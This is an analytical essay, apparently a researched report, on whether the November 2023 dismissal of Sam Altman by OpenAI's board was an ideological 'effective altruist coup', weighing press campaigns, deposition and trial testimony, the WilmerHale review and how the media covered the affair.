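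The people helping Sam Altman included Ron Conway, a veteran start-up investor; Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb; and Chris Lehane, a political consultant who had once fought housing regulations for Airbnb. According to The New Yorker, Lehane insisted that rogue effective altruists had carried out a coup. The magazine also reported that criticism of the board was relayed to Kara Swisher, and that other journalists were using her posts about the crisis as a source.

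Lehane had made a career of this kind of argument. Lapowsky, in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, credits him with coining the phrase "vast right-wing conspiracy" when he worked in Bill Clinton's White House. He later co-wrote a book on damage control whose commandments included "Respond with Overwhelming Force". In a talk at Amherst College, he advised anyone under attack to make public the attackers' agenda, "who's doing it, why they're doing it" and what they stood to gain.

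Calling the dismissal a coup by effective altruists follows that advice closely, because it turns attention from what the directors said about Altman to what sort of people they were. But the resemblance shows only that Lehane would have liked the story, and Lapowsky concedes that it is often hard to know what part he has played in any particular tactic. She wrote for Transformer, which is linked to one side of the dispute because its publisher has received money from the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the letter calling for a pause in AI development. Lehane advised Altman as a consultant during the crisis, joined OpenAI early in 2024 and was running its global policy work by August.

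Altman made a different case to investors. Farrow told the New Yorker's editor, David Remnick, in the WNYC Studios interview that Altman went to a number of them and complained that the board had fired him over something "vaporous". This is Farrow's paraphrase, and it doesn't mention effective altruists. Still, the complaint and the coup story support each other. Anyone who believed the directors had no real complaint would wonder why they had acted, and an ideological motive would explain it.

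### The idea was already inside the company

OpenAI's leaders were worried about being associated with effective altruism before the board dismissed Altman. The Wall Street Journal reported soon after the crisis that executives and employees had become increasingly afraid that the press would portray them as "a bunch of effective altruists", as one of them put it. Bankman-Fried's conviction at the start of November had increased that fear. On 15 November, two days before the dismissal, company leaders discussed the problem in a Slack channel that included Sutskever. One senior executive wrote that OpenAI needed to "uplevel" its "independence", which the Journal took to mean putting more distance between the company and the movement.

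Some of these fears centred on Toner because she had worked at Open Philanthropy. The New York Times reported separately that senior leaders, including Sutskever, had discussed whether she should leave the board. The passage about the Slack channel describes a worry about OpenAI's image. It does not quote anyone proposing to purge effective altruists from the company, though people often read the two reports as describing a single plan to do so.

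Peter Thiel, an investor and early backer of OpenAI, had repeatedly warned Altman that effective altruists concerned with AI safety had "taken over" the company, according to TBPN Digest (2025), a site that summarises a technology talk show. This is second-hand evidence of what was said in private. If it is accurate, someone Altman knew well had given him most of Lehane's explanation for the dismissal before it happened.

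These reports make it less likely that a consultant invented the story over a weekend, and more likely that some of the people who spread it believed it. An executive who had spent the autumn playing down the company's connection to effective altruism, and then saw two directors with ties to the movement vote out the chief executive, could easily have concluded that the movement was responsible. That executive would have had an interest in spreading the story while also believing it.

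### The dispute over "Decoding Intentions"

The quarrel over Toner's paper gave Altman's supporters their best example. Toner was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where she and two colleagues published *Decoding Intentions* in October 2023. CSET presents the paper as a guide to help policymakers judge the intentions of governments and companies developing AI, so that rivals do not misread one another and escalate by accident.

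The paper is about costly signals, which are actions that would require a sacrifice from someone insincere. Such actions are more informative than promises, because anyone can promise to be careful. The paper's example is Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released something similar. The paper says that by giving up the chance to be first, Anthropic showed it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that the release of ChatGPT seemed to have set off. It also discusses criticism of OpenAI for adding to the hype around AI. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, the paper linked ChatGPT to a possible "race to the bottom" in safety.

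Altman told Toner that she had harmed the company. The federal investigation he was worried about concerned a data breach that had exposed users' personal information, Futurism noted. Toner told the board that she wished she had phrased some things better, but that she had been writing for academics and had not expected a wider audience. After Altman objected, she also emailed the other directors about the paper and offered to answer questions, according to The Star's *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023).

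Altman then tried to have Toner removed from the board. He approached directors one at a time, and when they discussed it with each other, some concluded that he had misrepresented their views. Time reported in December 2023 that he had told one director that another wanted Toner off the board immediately, which two people familiar with the discussions said was untrue. A person familiar with Altman's side told Charles Duhigg of The New Yorker that Altman admitted he had been "ham-fisted" but denied trying to manipulate anyone.

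Altman's supporters could describe the dispute over Toner's paper as a fight with an effective altruist who preferred Anthropic, and the paper gives that description some basis. But any chief executive might object to a director who praised a competitor in print during a federal investigation, whatever her philosophy. The directors were complaining about what Altman had told them. Also, if Toner had left and not been replaced, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have held three of the five remaining seats. An argument about effective altruism was therefore useful to Altman's side before and during the crisis, because it offered a reason to remove her.

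### Investors and accelerationists take Altman's side

Many of the people who promoted the story did not need Altman's house to tell them to. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested in OpenAI and who stood to lose money if the company collapsed, publicly blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'", in a statement that Fortune (2023) quoted. He made the accusation under his own name, so readers could take his stake into account, which they could not do with an anonymous source.

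Andreessen's stream of posts, which Fortune had covered that Sunday, continued an argument he had been making all year. His manifesto had listed existential risk as its first enemy. Now a board with links to people who talked about that risk had dismissed the most famous chief executive in AI, which seemed to illustrate his argument.

Altman was an odd hero for this group, because many accelerationists suspected that OpenAI was calling for regulation to keep smaller competitors out. Andreessen had made a version of this charge in June 2023, in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed a distinction from the history of Prohibition between "Baptists", who sincerely want a ban, and "bootleggers", who expect to profit from one. The bootleggers of AI, he wrote, were chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of approved companies. Few chief executives fitted this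 description better than Altman, though Andreessen did not name him.

The dismissal changed what Altman represented to accelerationists. In May he had asked the Senate for a licensing agency, but in November people with ties to effective altruism fired him, and accelerationists could defend him on that ground without agreeing with anything he had told the Senate. Their support is much better evidence of whom they disliked than of what Altman believed. It still made the crisis look more like a battle between two movements, because one of them had now taken a side.

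Nothing in the public record shows that Andreessen coordinated his posts with Lehane or anyone else at the house. He posted often to a large audience and had recently published a manifesto. People with similar opinions often say similar things about the same event, which an outside reader can easily mistake for coordination.

### The directors' silence and Shear's denial

The directors chose not to contest any of this. They kept quiet on legal advice, and two people familiar with their thinking told Duhigg that the directors felt bound by confidentiality. They would not even mention Altman's attempt to remove Toner, which was the easiest example to explain. They also did not use a stack of memos in which Sutskever had set out his complaints.

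This caution hurt the board's case. Reporters who asked the board for an example of Altman's dishonesty got none, while his friends were available at all hours. Farrow, who is no apologist for Altman, said in the WNYC Studios interview that the old board had handled itself badly and been far from transparent. A lawyer might answer that publishing accusations against a chief executive invites a lawsuit, and that the directors could not have known on Friday that they had only until Tuesday to win the argument.

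The only remark by a director that became public made things worse. Toner had said that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Fortune reported that she defended the remark that December by saying that OpenAI's duty was to make AGI benefit humanity. She told The Wall Street Journal that she had made it after a lawyer for OpenAI suggested that the directors might be breaching their duties if the company collapsed, so she was disputing a point of law.

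The clearest public denial of the ideological explanation came from Shear, who wrote that the dismissal was not over "any specific disagreement on safety" and that the board's reasoning was "completely different". He added that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models. This addition received less attention than the denial, but it is stronger evidence against the story of a coup, because directors who had seized the company to stop it would be unlikely to promise their new chief executive that he could keep selling its products.

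Shear's statement is limited evidence because the board had appointed him and he had mostly heard its side. He was also trying to calm several hundred employees who were preparing to leave, most of whom would have been glad to hear that the products were safe. And his word "specific" does not rule out a general fear that a man who misled his directors could not be trusted with dangerous technology. Even so, he was a named source with direct access to the directors, speaking during the crisis, and most of the coverage that blamed effective altruism had no source as good.

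### Did the campaign shape the coverage?

In *OpenAI #12*, Mowshowitz called the story that the board fired Altman over safety a false narrative. He said that Altman's allies had largely spread it, together with people hostile to anyone who fears losing control of AI, and that they had often exploited effective altruism's bad press to do so. He relied on leaks and on anonymous sources who had confirmed his own account of a struggle over control of the board. That evidence mainly concerns why the directors acted, and the story could be false even if Altman's allies didn't start it. Mowshowitz also shares the fears they were mocking, which gave him his own reasons to suspect them.

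The main difficulty is timing. The New Yorker gives no date for Lehane's claim, and all the parts of the story were in circulation so early that he could have assembled his version from the newspapers. OpenAI's own employees had used the word "coup" at Friday's staff meeting. The word "rogue" was in a headline by 10:33 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday, in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (O'Brien, 2023), an article about Brockman's protest. The Times and the Post added effective altruism to the story later that day, and the labels for the two camps predated the crisis. By 9:46 on Monday morning, *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* (Roberts, 2023) had described a "shocking coup" and compared the affair with the collapse of FTX.

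The earliest reports also contain details that Altman's side had little reason to supply, such as Bloomberg's account of his fundraising in the Middle East. An ally of Altman might well have wanted readers to know that Sutskever resented his reduced role, so the sourcing may have been mixed, but the reports don't read as if Altman's side scripted them.

Swisher is the most promising link between the campaign and the early coverage, because Fortune relied partly on her for its Saturday article, one of the first to use the labels "accelerationists" and "doomers". If the criticism of the board reached her on Friday, it could have reached Fortune through her. But she posted about a split between profit and nonprofit. The link would explain the story of a coup by effective altruists only if someone also told her about rogue effective altruists and she passed that on.

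Use of the word "coup" is not enough to show who promoted the story either. People with no connection to Lehane use it because it is short and dramatic. Six months after the dismissal, Fortune (2024) still called it a "coup" and the directors "plotters", in an article about Toner's own account of Altman's dishonesty. Remnick called it "the coup attempt" in 2026 while interviewing the two reporters who had exposed the campaign. The word favours Altman because it implies that power was rightfully his, although four of the six directors had used a power that the bylaws gave them.

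Better evidence may exist, since Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI has made many private messages from that weekend public. Internal Tech Emails, a site that publishes company correspondence from court records, has one that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, sent at 7:31 on Sunday morning to Nadella and Frank X. Shaw, the company's head of communications, among others. The site describes it as an explanation of why the board had really fired Altman. Shaw therefore had a senior colleague's account of the dismissal by Sunday, but the Times and the Post had published theirs the day before. GeekWire reported on a text thread in which Altman, Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, discussed candidates for a new board, one of whom drew a "strong, strong no" from Scott. Those messages show close coordination over who would govern OpenAI, but they do not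 show anyone briefing a reporter about effective altruists.

The case requires a dated message of that kind from Lehane, Conway, Chesky or someone working with them, containing a claim that the recipient later published and had not already read elsewhere. A journalist's account of who suggested the angle would also help, and a draft that changed after a call from the house would be stronger evidence still. If the Times's notes showed that people close to Sutskever had brought up effective altruism first, the campaign could have amplified that part of the story but not started it.

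Any influence Lehane had on the coverage is probably to be found in the harsher commentary. His version had a single villain, whereas The Economist criticised both camps and put Altman somewhere between them, so its article seems unlikely to have resulted from the twelve hours of telephone calls a day. The Daily Beast was much closer to his version when it claimed that a tiny group of doomsayers had "hijacked" OpenAI, but this was an opinion piece whose writer could have reached that view by reading Saturday's papers and Andreessen's posts.

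## What does later evidence say about why the board acted?

The story of a coup by effective altruists could be true regardless of who started it. Commentators have conflated three claims about the directors' motives. One is that effective altruists dismissed Altman to slow AI down. Another is that the directors dismissed him for dishonesty, which they found intolerable because his company might build something dangerous. The simplest is that safety had nothing to do with it, and that the directors dismissed him because they could no longer believe him, as the board of a supermarket chain would have done.

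If the directors wanted to slow AI down, the complaints against Altman should have come from people who shared that aim, and the directors should have used their power to hold back products. If their fears about AI made them less willing to put up with a liar, they should have cared most about lies concerning safety. If they cared only about trust, a lie about an investment fund should have mattered to them as much as one about a safety review.

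Much of the best evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). He sued in February 2024, alleging that its leaders had abandoned the nonprofit mission he had funded. Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Murati gave sworn depositions, and jurors in Oakland heard evidence from all four in May 2026. Musk, who owns a rival AI company, needed Altman to look untrustworthy. Judging by their questions, OpenAI's lawyers wanted the old board to look hasty and badly informed. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported, but the outcome did not depend on why the board had acted.

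### Complaints from senior staff

On 8 December 2023, three weeks after the dismissal, The Washington Post published the first detailed alternative to the ideological explanation. It reported that a few senior leaders had gone to the board that autumn with concerns about Altman. Slashdot's *Before Sam Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Leaders Were Warned of Abusive Behavior* quotes the article at length. The leaders, some of whom managed large teams, alleged that Altman had been psychologically abusive, had set employees against each other and had created "pockets of chaos and delays". The complaint about delays is hard to explain if the leaders wanted AI to arrive more slowly.

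The Post relied on two anonymous people familiar with the board's thinking. According to The Daily Beast's *Senior OpenAI Leaders Claimed Sam Altman Was ‘Psychologically Abusive’ Before Ouster*, they also said that several directors had similar experiences with Altman and that some felt he had lied to them. These sources probably sympathised with the directors, who had just lost and needed a better explanation than the one they had given in November.

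Toner gave a similar account under her own name on a TED podcast in May 2024. She said the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released (Hetzner, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, 2024). She also said that two executives had told the directors of psychological abuse and a "toxic atmosphere" (Windows Central, *An ex-OpenAI board member says reports of psychological abuse*, 2024). She was defending a decision that had led to her losing her board seat. Her account also does not fully corroborate the Post's, because both may come from the same few people. Later testimony suggests that the two executives were Sutskever and Murati, who may also have been among the Post's "senior leaders".

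Shivon Zilis, a technology investor who left the board earlier in 2023, testified that "the entire board" had expressed extreme concern that a release as big as ChatGPT had happened without any word to the directors. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that this was the first worry about Altman she raised inside the company. Zilis is close to Musk, whose lawyers also represented her, so she was not a neutral witness, but she had also sent Altman a warm message after his dismissal. She complained that nobody had told the board about the release, not that ChatGPT was dangerous.

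### The WilmerHale review

On 8 March 2024, a committee of two members of OpenAI's new board, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, published the company's own account of why the previous board acted, in a summary of about a page. The committee had interviewed several law firms and chosen WilmerHale to investigate, as OpenAI announced in December 2023. The firm's lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

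In that summary, which OpenAI posted when it announced that Altman would rejoin the board, WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a "breakdown in trust". It found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. It also found that the old directors had expected to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that they would destabilise the company. Directors who meant to hold AI back by crippling OpenAI would have expected to destabilise it.

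The summary is more favourable to the old board than its reputation suggests. WilmerHale concluded that the notice of 17 November, which complained about Altman's candour, had accurately given the directors' reasons. It also found that they had acted within their "broad discretion", though in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. Its only finding about Altman was that his conduct "did not mandate removal". This does little to clear him, since a board may dismiss a chief executive for much less. The summary leaves open whether he had lied.

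OpenAI did not publish the full report, as OODA Loop (2024) noted, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers defined their categories. If a director objected that Altman had misinformed the board about a safety review, a lawyer could reasonably count that as a problem of trust. The company had a commercial reason to prefer that label to a problem of safety, since Taylor's statement to reporters that it was "simply a breakdown in trust" is reassuring to potential customers.

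The people overseeing the review also had to work with Altman. McCauley testified that she had doubted Taylor could judge Altman impartially, because Altman had earlier proposed him for the board. She recalled, rather hesitantly, that Taylor had told D'Angelo he had known Altman for a long time and had many connections to him. Heath (2026) published this passage from her deposition in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, with other highlights from the newly unsealed evidence. Sutskever, by contrast, knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, though he said he had been too far removed from the review to judge it. Zilis told the jury that her greatest worry was that the investigators had not told the public what really happened.

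None of this gives much reason to think WilmerHale was wrong about the pace of development. Shear said much the same during the crisis, and so have the witnesses who had the least reason to help OpenAI. WilmerHale's finding on "product safety" is less certain because it depends so much on what the phrase covers.

### Sutskever's memos

In the autumn of 2023 Sutskever sent Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo a 52-page memo about Altman and a separate one about Brockman. The New Yorker reported that the material totalled about 70 pages. Sutskever described it in a deposition on 1 October 2025. A user of LessWrong, a web forum where AI risk is a common topic, posted part of the deposition as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*.

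On the first page of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of pitting them against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo by disappearing email because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the directors' discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

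Most of the examples in the published part of the transcript are about management. Sutskever wrote, for instance, that Altman had told him and another researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run. One example is especially hard to reconcile with the theory of an effective altruist plot, because in it Sutskever criticised Altman for being too soft on Dario Amodei, whom The Economist used as its example of a doomer. Before he left to found Anthropic, Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever complained that Altman had neither accepted nor rejected these conditions, and testified that Altman should have rejected them outright.

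Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but said he had not been planning it because it "didn't seem feasible" until several directors had left and most of those remaining were "not obviously friendly with Sam". Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported his trial testimony that he had collected evidence for about a year and had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time". People who call the affair a coup can fairly point to the secrecy and the waiting. But the departures explain much of why the board acted in late 2023, without requiring an alarming discovery like the one in the rumours about Q*.

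OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, exposed a serious weakness in the memo, its heavy reliance on Murati. Most or all of the screenshots came from her. Sutskever had written that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. The memo named people the directors might want to question, but Sutskever did not question them himself and recalled no discussion among the directors about doing so. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He called the board's process "rushed" and blamed its inexperience. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but had not learned any facts that changed his view.

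Sutskever's financial interests would, if anything, have led him to protect Altman. He held about $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares when he voted, according to a text message that Heath quoted. When he testified, he still owned a stake, which had grown in value, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. He testified that he signed the employees' letter to keep the company from being destroyed, Fortune (2026) reported, so his change of sides that Monday does not mean he had come to trust Altman.

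In the deposition, Eddy also read Sutskever two passages from an article about the dismissal by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who published a biography of Altman, *The Optimist*, in 2025. Sutskever confirmed her main point, that he had been waiting for a board that would allow Altman's replacement. He denied that he had expected employees to cheer, and said he had thought they would not feel strongly either way.

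### Murati's part

Murati supplied much of the case against Altman, then was the first to sign the letter demanding his return. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) traced her complaints to a document dated 30 September 2022, which she apparently gave to Altman. In it, she wrote that "constant panic" about projects, people and goals was producing chaos, and that OpenAI talked about focus but tried to do everything at once. She asked him to bring his concerns to her directly so that she would not hear them from others.

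At the trial, Murati stood by these criticisms, calling them "completely management related". She testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Murati now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab, and had an awkward role in the crisis to explain. But she wrote the 2022 document more than a year before the crisis, when she had no such role to explain.

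Murati also did not oppose rapid deployment. In a 2022 text exchange that Heath published, she argued that people were "hungry to build things" and that OpenAI should bring its technology to as many of them as possible. She did object to rushing out a model, whatever the consequences, because a rival, Stability AI, was about to publish a similar one. In the same exchange, Sutskever worried that OpenAI was not doing enough "to really hurt stability". His remark is harder to interpret because Stability AI gave its models away, which someone worried about safety might dislike as much as a competitor would. But if the directors wanted to slow OpenAI down, Murati was a strange choice as interim chief executive.

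The directors seem to have relied on Murati to make the dismissal acceptable to the staff. Toner testified that Murati did not want to stay in the post unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. According to Toner, Murati wanted to find out "which way the wind would blow" and did not see that she was the person best able to legitimize the decision, or that the outcome depended on her. Hagey reported that the directors felt unable to reveal how much of their evidence had come from Murati. If so, they stayed silent during the crisis partly to protect a source who was by then campaigning against them.

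Murati, by contrast, testified that the board had not followed "a process that could be trusted". She added that after his return, Altman still told people what they wanted to hear and delayed controversial decisions or never made them. She could want him back and still believe most of what she had told the directors about him.

Altman rejects the accusations. When he testified, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told him that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all sworn that he had lied to them or misled them. Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree, according to The Mendocino Voice. He also testified that the only reason the board gave for firing him was that he had been less than forthcoming, Quartz (2026) reported.

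Altman has a fair complaint about the procedure. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026) reports that Toner acknowledged in her deposition that neither Altman nor Brockman had been able to give his side, and that the directors had not looked at the two men's personnel files. This makes it more likely that some of the accusations were exaggerated or wrong, but it has less bearing on motive, because directors can sincerely act on evidence they should have checked.

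### What Toner and McCauley said under oath

Several of the incidents Toner described had nothing to do with safety. In the passages Heath published, she said D'Angelo had asked about OpenAI's start-up fund after other investors questioned him over dinner. The directors learned from later emails that Altman owned the fund. He had sat on the board as an independent director, which was supposed to mean he had no financial interest in OpenAI. Lopatto, who followed the testimony for The Verge, understood the fund to be the primary reason for the dismissal, though Toner said there was no single cause.

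On another occasion, according to Toner, Altman wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to the political campaign of Will Hurd, a former director whom he expected to return to the board. He dropped the idea after Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo objected. Toner saw his considering it as a sign of "total disregard for the board's independence". A director could object to either episode without holding any opinion about the future of AI.

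McCauley's evidence brings safety back in. A lawyer asked her whether each of six incidents had contributed to the decision, and she said yes to all six:

- Altman's slowness in agreeing to add an AI safety expert to the board
- his statement that the company's safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4
- his failure to disclose that a test of GPT-4 had gone ahead in India without the safety board's review
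- his failure to tell the directors about ChatGPT before its release
- his false report that McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board
- his statement that the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from safety review

Four of the six incidents concern safety reviews or safety expertise. But the lawyer chose the incidents and McCauley only agreed to them, so the proportion may reflect what was useful in court more than what concerned her in 2023. When she described the directors' concerns in her own words, she sorted them into "buckets": resistance to oversight, lies, and the worries of senior leaders. A local reporter's account of her testimony in Piedmont Exedra also quoted her as saying that the directors doubted their control over the business at a time when "the stakes" were "going to get a lot higher". The reporter took her to mean the stakes for AI safety.

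The safety board in these examples was the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft panel that reviewed models before release. The best-supported allegation concerns GPT-4 Turbo, the faster and cheaper model that Altman presented eleven days before his dismissal. Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a model to skip the review. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

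Sutskever included the GPT-4 Turbo episode in his memo, and McCauley recalled screenshots of it, but Sutskever got both the story and the screenshots from Murati, so the three accounts are not independent. He did not speak to Jason Kwon, the company lawyer whose opinion Altman had allegedly misreported, and he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had eventually gone through the review. Murati was at least testifying about something Altman had said to her, but she accused him only of misreporting legal advice, not of releasing a dangerous model.

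A false statement of that kind matters more at an AI company than at a supermarket. Toner testified that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test whether one was safe. The three outside directors could not examine GPT-4 themselves, so they depended on Altman to tell them honestly whether the people responsible for examining it had done so. If he gave a false answer, they lost their only practical check, and they would have had reason to mind even if they thought the model was harmless.

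OpenAI's directors also had a legal reason to treat safety as part of the job, whether or not they belonged to any movement. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a nonprofit's directors owe their loyalty to its mission and may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing it. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review and had falsely said that none was needed. Schizer replied that no board could accept this, even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and he was judging hypothetical facts, but his general point about a nonprofit's duties is uncontroversial.

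The directors also seem to have cared about who would control the technology. On the Sunday night of the crisis, Murati texted Altman that the board members "don't care if everyone quits" and just did not want his "hand on agi". This was her summary of their views, written to the man they had dismissed, but it fits a remark by Sutskever that Karen Hao reported in *Empire of AI* (2025), that Altman was not the person who should have his finger on the button for AGI.

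OpenAI's founders held the same view, which makes it harder to read these remarks as effective altruist doctrine. Altman testified that the founders had felt no single person should control AGI, according to OPB. In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever refused to let Musk have control, and Zilis described them in an email at the time as "holding firm".

This evidence supports the claim that fear of dangerous AI made the alleged dishonesty harder to tolerate, at least for McCauley and Sutskever. It is hard to conclude more than that, because nobody seems to have asked the directors whether they would have dismissed Altman for the fund, the campaign donation and the treatment of Toner alone. WilmerHale's conclusion that the directors acted from a loss of trust is compatible with the claim. They could have had no objection to any particular product and still have thought that a company trying to build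 AGI needed a more truthful chief executive than most.

### Ties to effective altruism and the talks with Anthropic

Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism through Open Philanthropy and a charity in the movement. Before the crisis, the board had considered adding a safety specialist. According to Heath, the candidates included Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety; Paul Christiano, who had led safety research at OpenAI; and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. Toner testified that Altman mostly proposed people with commercial start-up backgrounds instead, and that he "contributed to us significantly being deadlocked".

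Opinions about AI therefore did play a part in the struggle over who would sit on the board. The two sides disagreed about whether to add more directors who worried about catastrophe or more who knew how to run a business. This episode is better evidence for the two-camp story than Toner's résumé. But a disagreement over who should supervise OpenAI does not amount to a plan to stop work, and a safety specialist on the board would have had one vote on what the company did next.

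The best evidence for an ideological motive dates from the day after the dismissal. Sutskever testified that on the Saturday, or possibly the Sunday, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which side had approached the other. The directors then held a call with Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, both Anthropic founders. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but he recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly.

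Toner confirmed in her deposition that the directors had discussed a merger and making Dario Amodei OpenAI's chief executive. She had thought it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". Someone who already believed in a coup would see this as a sign that effective altruists had removed Altman in order to offer his company to a competitor with roots in their movement.

But the sequence of events fits improvisation better than a plan to give OpenAI to Anthropic. If the directors had dismissed Altman for that purpose, they would presumably have checked beforehand whether Anthropic could take over OpenAI. Instead they named Murati interim chief executive, discovered over the weekend that she would not defend them, and replaced her with Shear. A handover to Anthropic would not have been an obvious way to stop AI either, since Anthropic was building large models of its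 own. The talks do suggest that Toner trusted Anthropic's leaders more than Altman, as readers of her paper on costly signals might have guessed.

Eddy tried to establish a longer chain of associations by asking Sutskever whether Toner had worked with Open Philanthropy, whether Open Philanthropy was linked to Holden Karnofsky, whether Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei, and whether the Amodeis ran Anthropic. Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's connection to Open Philanthropy. He agreed with most of the rest, though Eddy briefly confused Daniela Amodei's husband with her brother. Two years after the crisis, OpenAI's lawyer was still pursuing the effective altruist connection, but this line of questioning did not establish what the directors intended, only that these people were connected.

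Sutskever is also a poor fit for the movement. He feared advanced AI, but he thought it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for Toner to publish her paper while she was a director, and at one point he supported asking her to leave the board. When she said that destroying OpenAI could be consistent with its mission, he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that might be true, but he thought it was "definitely" not true then. Sutskever and Toner's votes to dismiss Altman are easier to explain by a shared distrust of him than by membership in the same faction.

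According to a New York Times report that Willison quoted, the scientist who later founded Anthropic and several of his colleagues asked the board to push Altman out in 2021, and left when they failed. People who believe in a plot can see the 2023 dismissal as a second attempt by the same group. It is at least as likely that how Altman managed people had turned two groups of senior colleagues against him, since Sutskever belonged only to the later one.

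D'Angelo is the hardest of the four directors to fit into an ideological account. Reporters who looked for effective altruists on the board found no link between him and the movement. Yet Sutskever thought D'Angelo was most likely the one who had asked him for screenshots, the request that led to the memo.

In April 2023, according to Toner, Altman emailed the board to say that D'Angelo had too large a conflict of interest and should step down. D'Angelo's company, Quora, sold a chatbot product, Poe, that used models from OpenAI and its competitors. The directors had already agreed that only close involvement with a company training its own rival models would disqualify someone, and Quora wasn't training any. Brockman then gave another reason, that D'Angelo's being both a customer and a director was confusing staff. Toner said Altman promised to talk to D'Angelo about it, but she later learned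 that he had never tried to resolve the problem and had complained only that Poe used Anthropic's models. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" to remove a director who had begun to supervise them more actively.

That is Toner's interpretation, and Altman may sincerely have thought that Quora's interests conflicted with OpenAI's. D'Angelo could say which explanation is right, and whether the episode influenced him seven months later, when his vote completed the majority. He then stayed on the board that took Altman back. But he is not on Heath's list of the main figures whose depositions the court unsealed in January 2026.

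## Where were the AI ethics critics in the coverage?

The way journalists explained the crisis could affect whose views on AI were heard, whatever the directors' motives were. Critics of the two-camp story say it pushed aside people such as Gebru and Bender, who had been one side of the main public argument about AI that spring. This charge is easier to check if we ask whether each article quoted an AI ethics critic, whether it mentioned harms that AI was already causing, and whether it presented the ethics critics' view as a separate position.

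### Eight articles

Five explanations of the dismissal are free to read in full. Axios published *The culture clash behind OpenAI's CEO firing* (2023) the day after the dismissal, and NPR published Allyn's *How OpenAI’s origins explain the Sam Altman drama* (2023) a week later. The other three are The Economist's article on doomers and boomers and the pieces by Goudarzi and Columbia Journalism Review. Three more free articles cover the all-male board that took over at the end of the crisis: Adamczyk and Abrams' *Sam Altman is back at OpenAI. Where are the women?* (2023) for Fortune, Thorbecke's *OpenAI’s technology is upending our everyday lives* for CNN, and one from the technology site VentureBeat.

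These eight are examples rather than a representative sample. They leave out the early reports by Bloomberg, The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Atlantic, which much of the other coverage repeated.

| Article | Ethics critic quoted? | Present harms mentioned? | Ethics critics' view given as a position? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the dismissal* | | | |
| Axios, 18 November | No | No | No |
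| The Economist, 19 November | No | No | No |
| Goudarzi, 20 November | No | One sentence, on workers, the environment and society | No |
| Allyn, 24 November | No | Disinformation, job loss, impersonation, corporate power | No |
| Columbia Journalism Review, 30 November | No | Corporate power only | No |
| *On the new board* | | | |
| Adamczyk and Abrams, 27 November | No | Biased output | No |
| VentureBeat, 30 November | Yes | Biased training data | No |
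| Thorbecke, December | Yes | Bias, artists' work, jobs | Yes, but without the two camps |

None of the five explanations quotes an ethics critic. The only outsider Axios quoted was Ron Conway, who was helping Altman and called the dismissal a coup. Goudarzi ended with a post by Nasrin Mostafazadeh, the co-founder of an AI start-up, who told people to stop following the drama and rewatch *The Imitation Game*. Columbia Journalism Review ended with the view of Benedict Evans, a technology analyst, that the attempt to slow AI down would speed it up.

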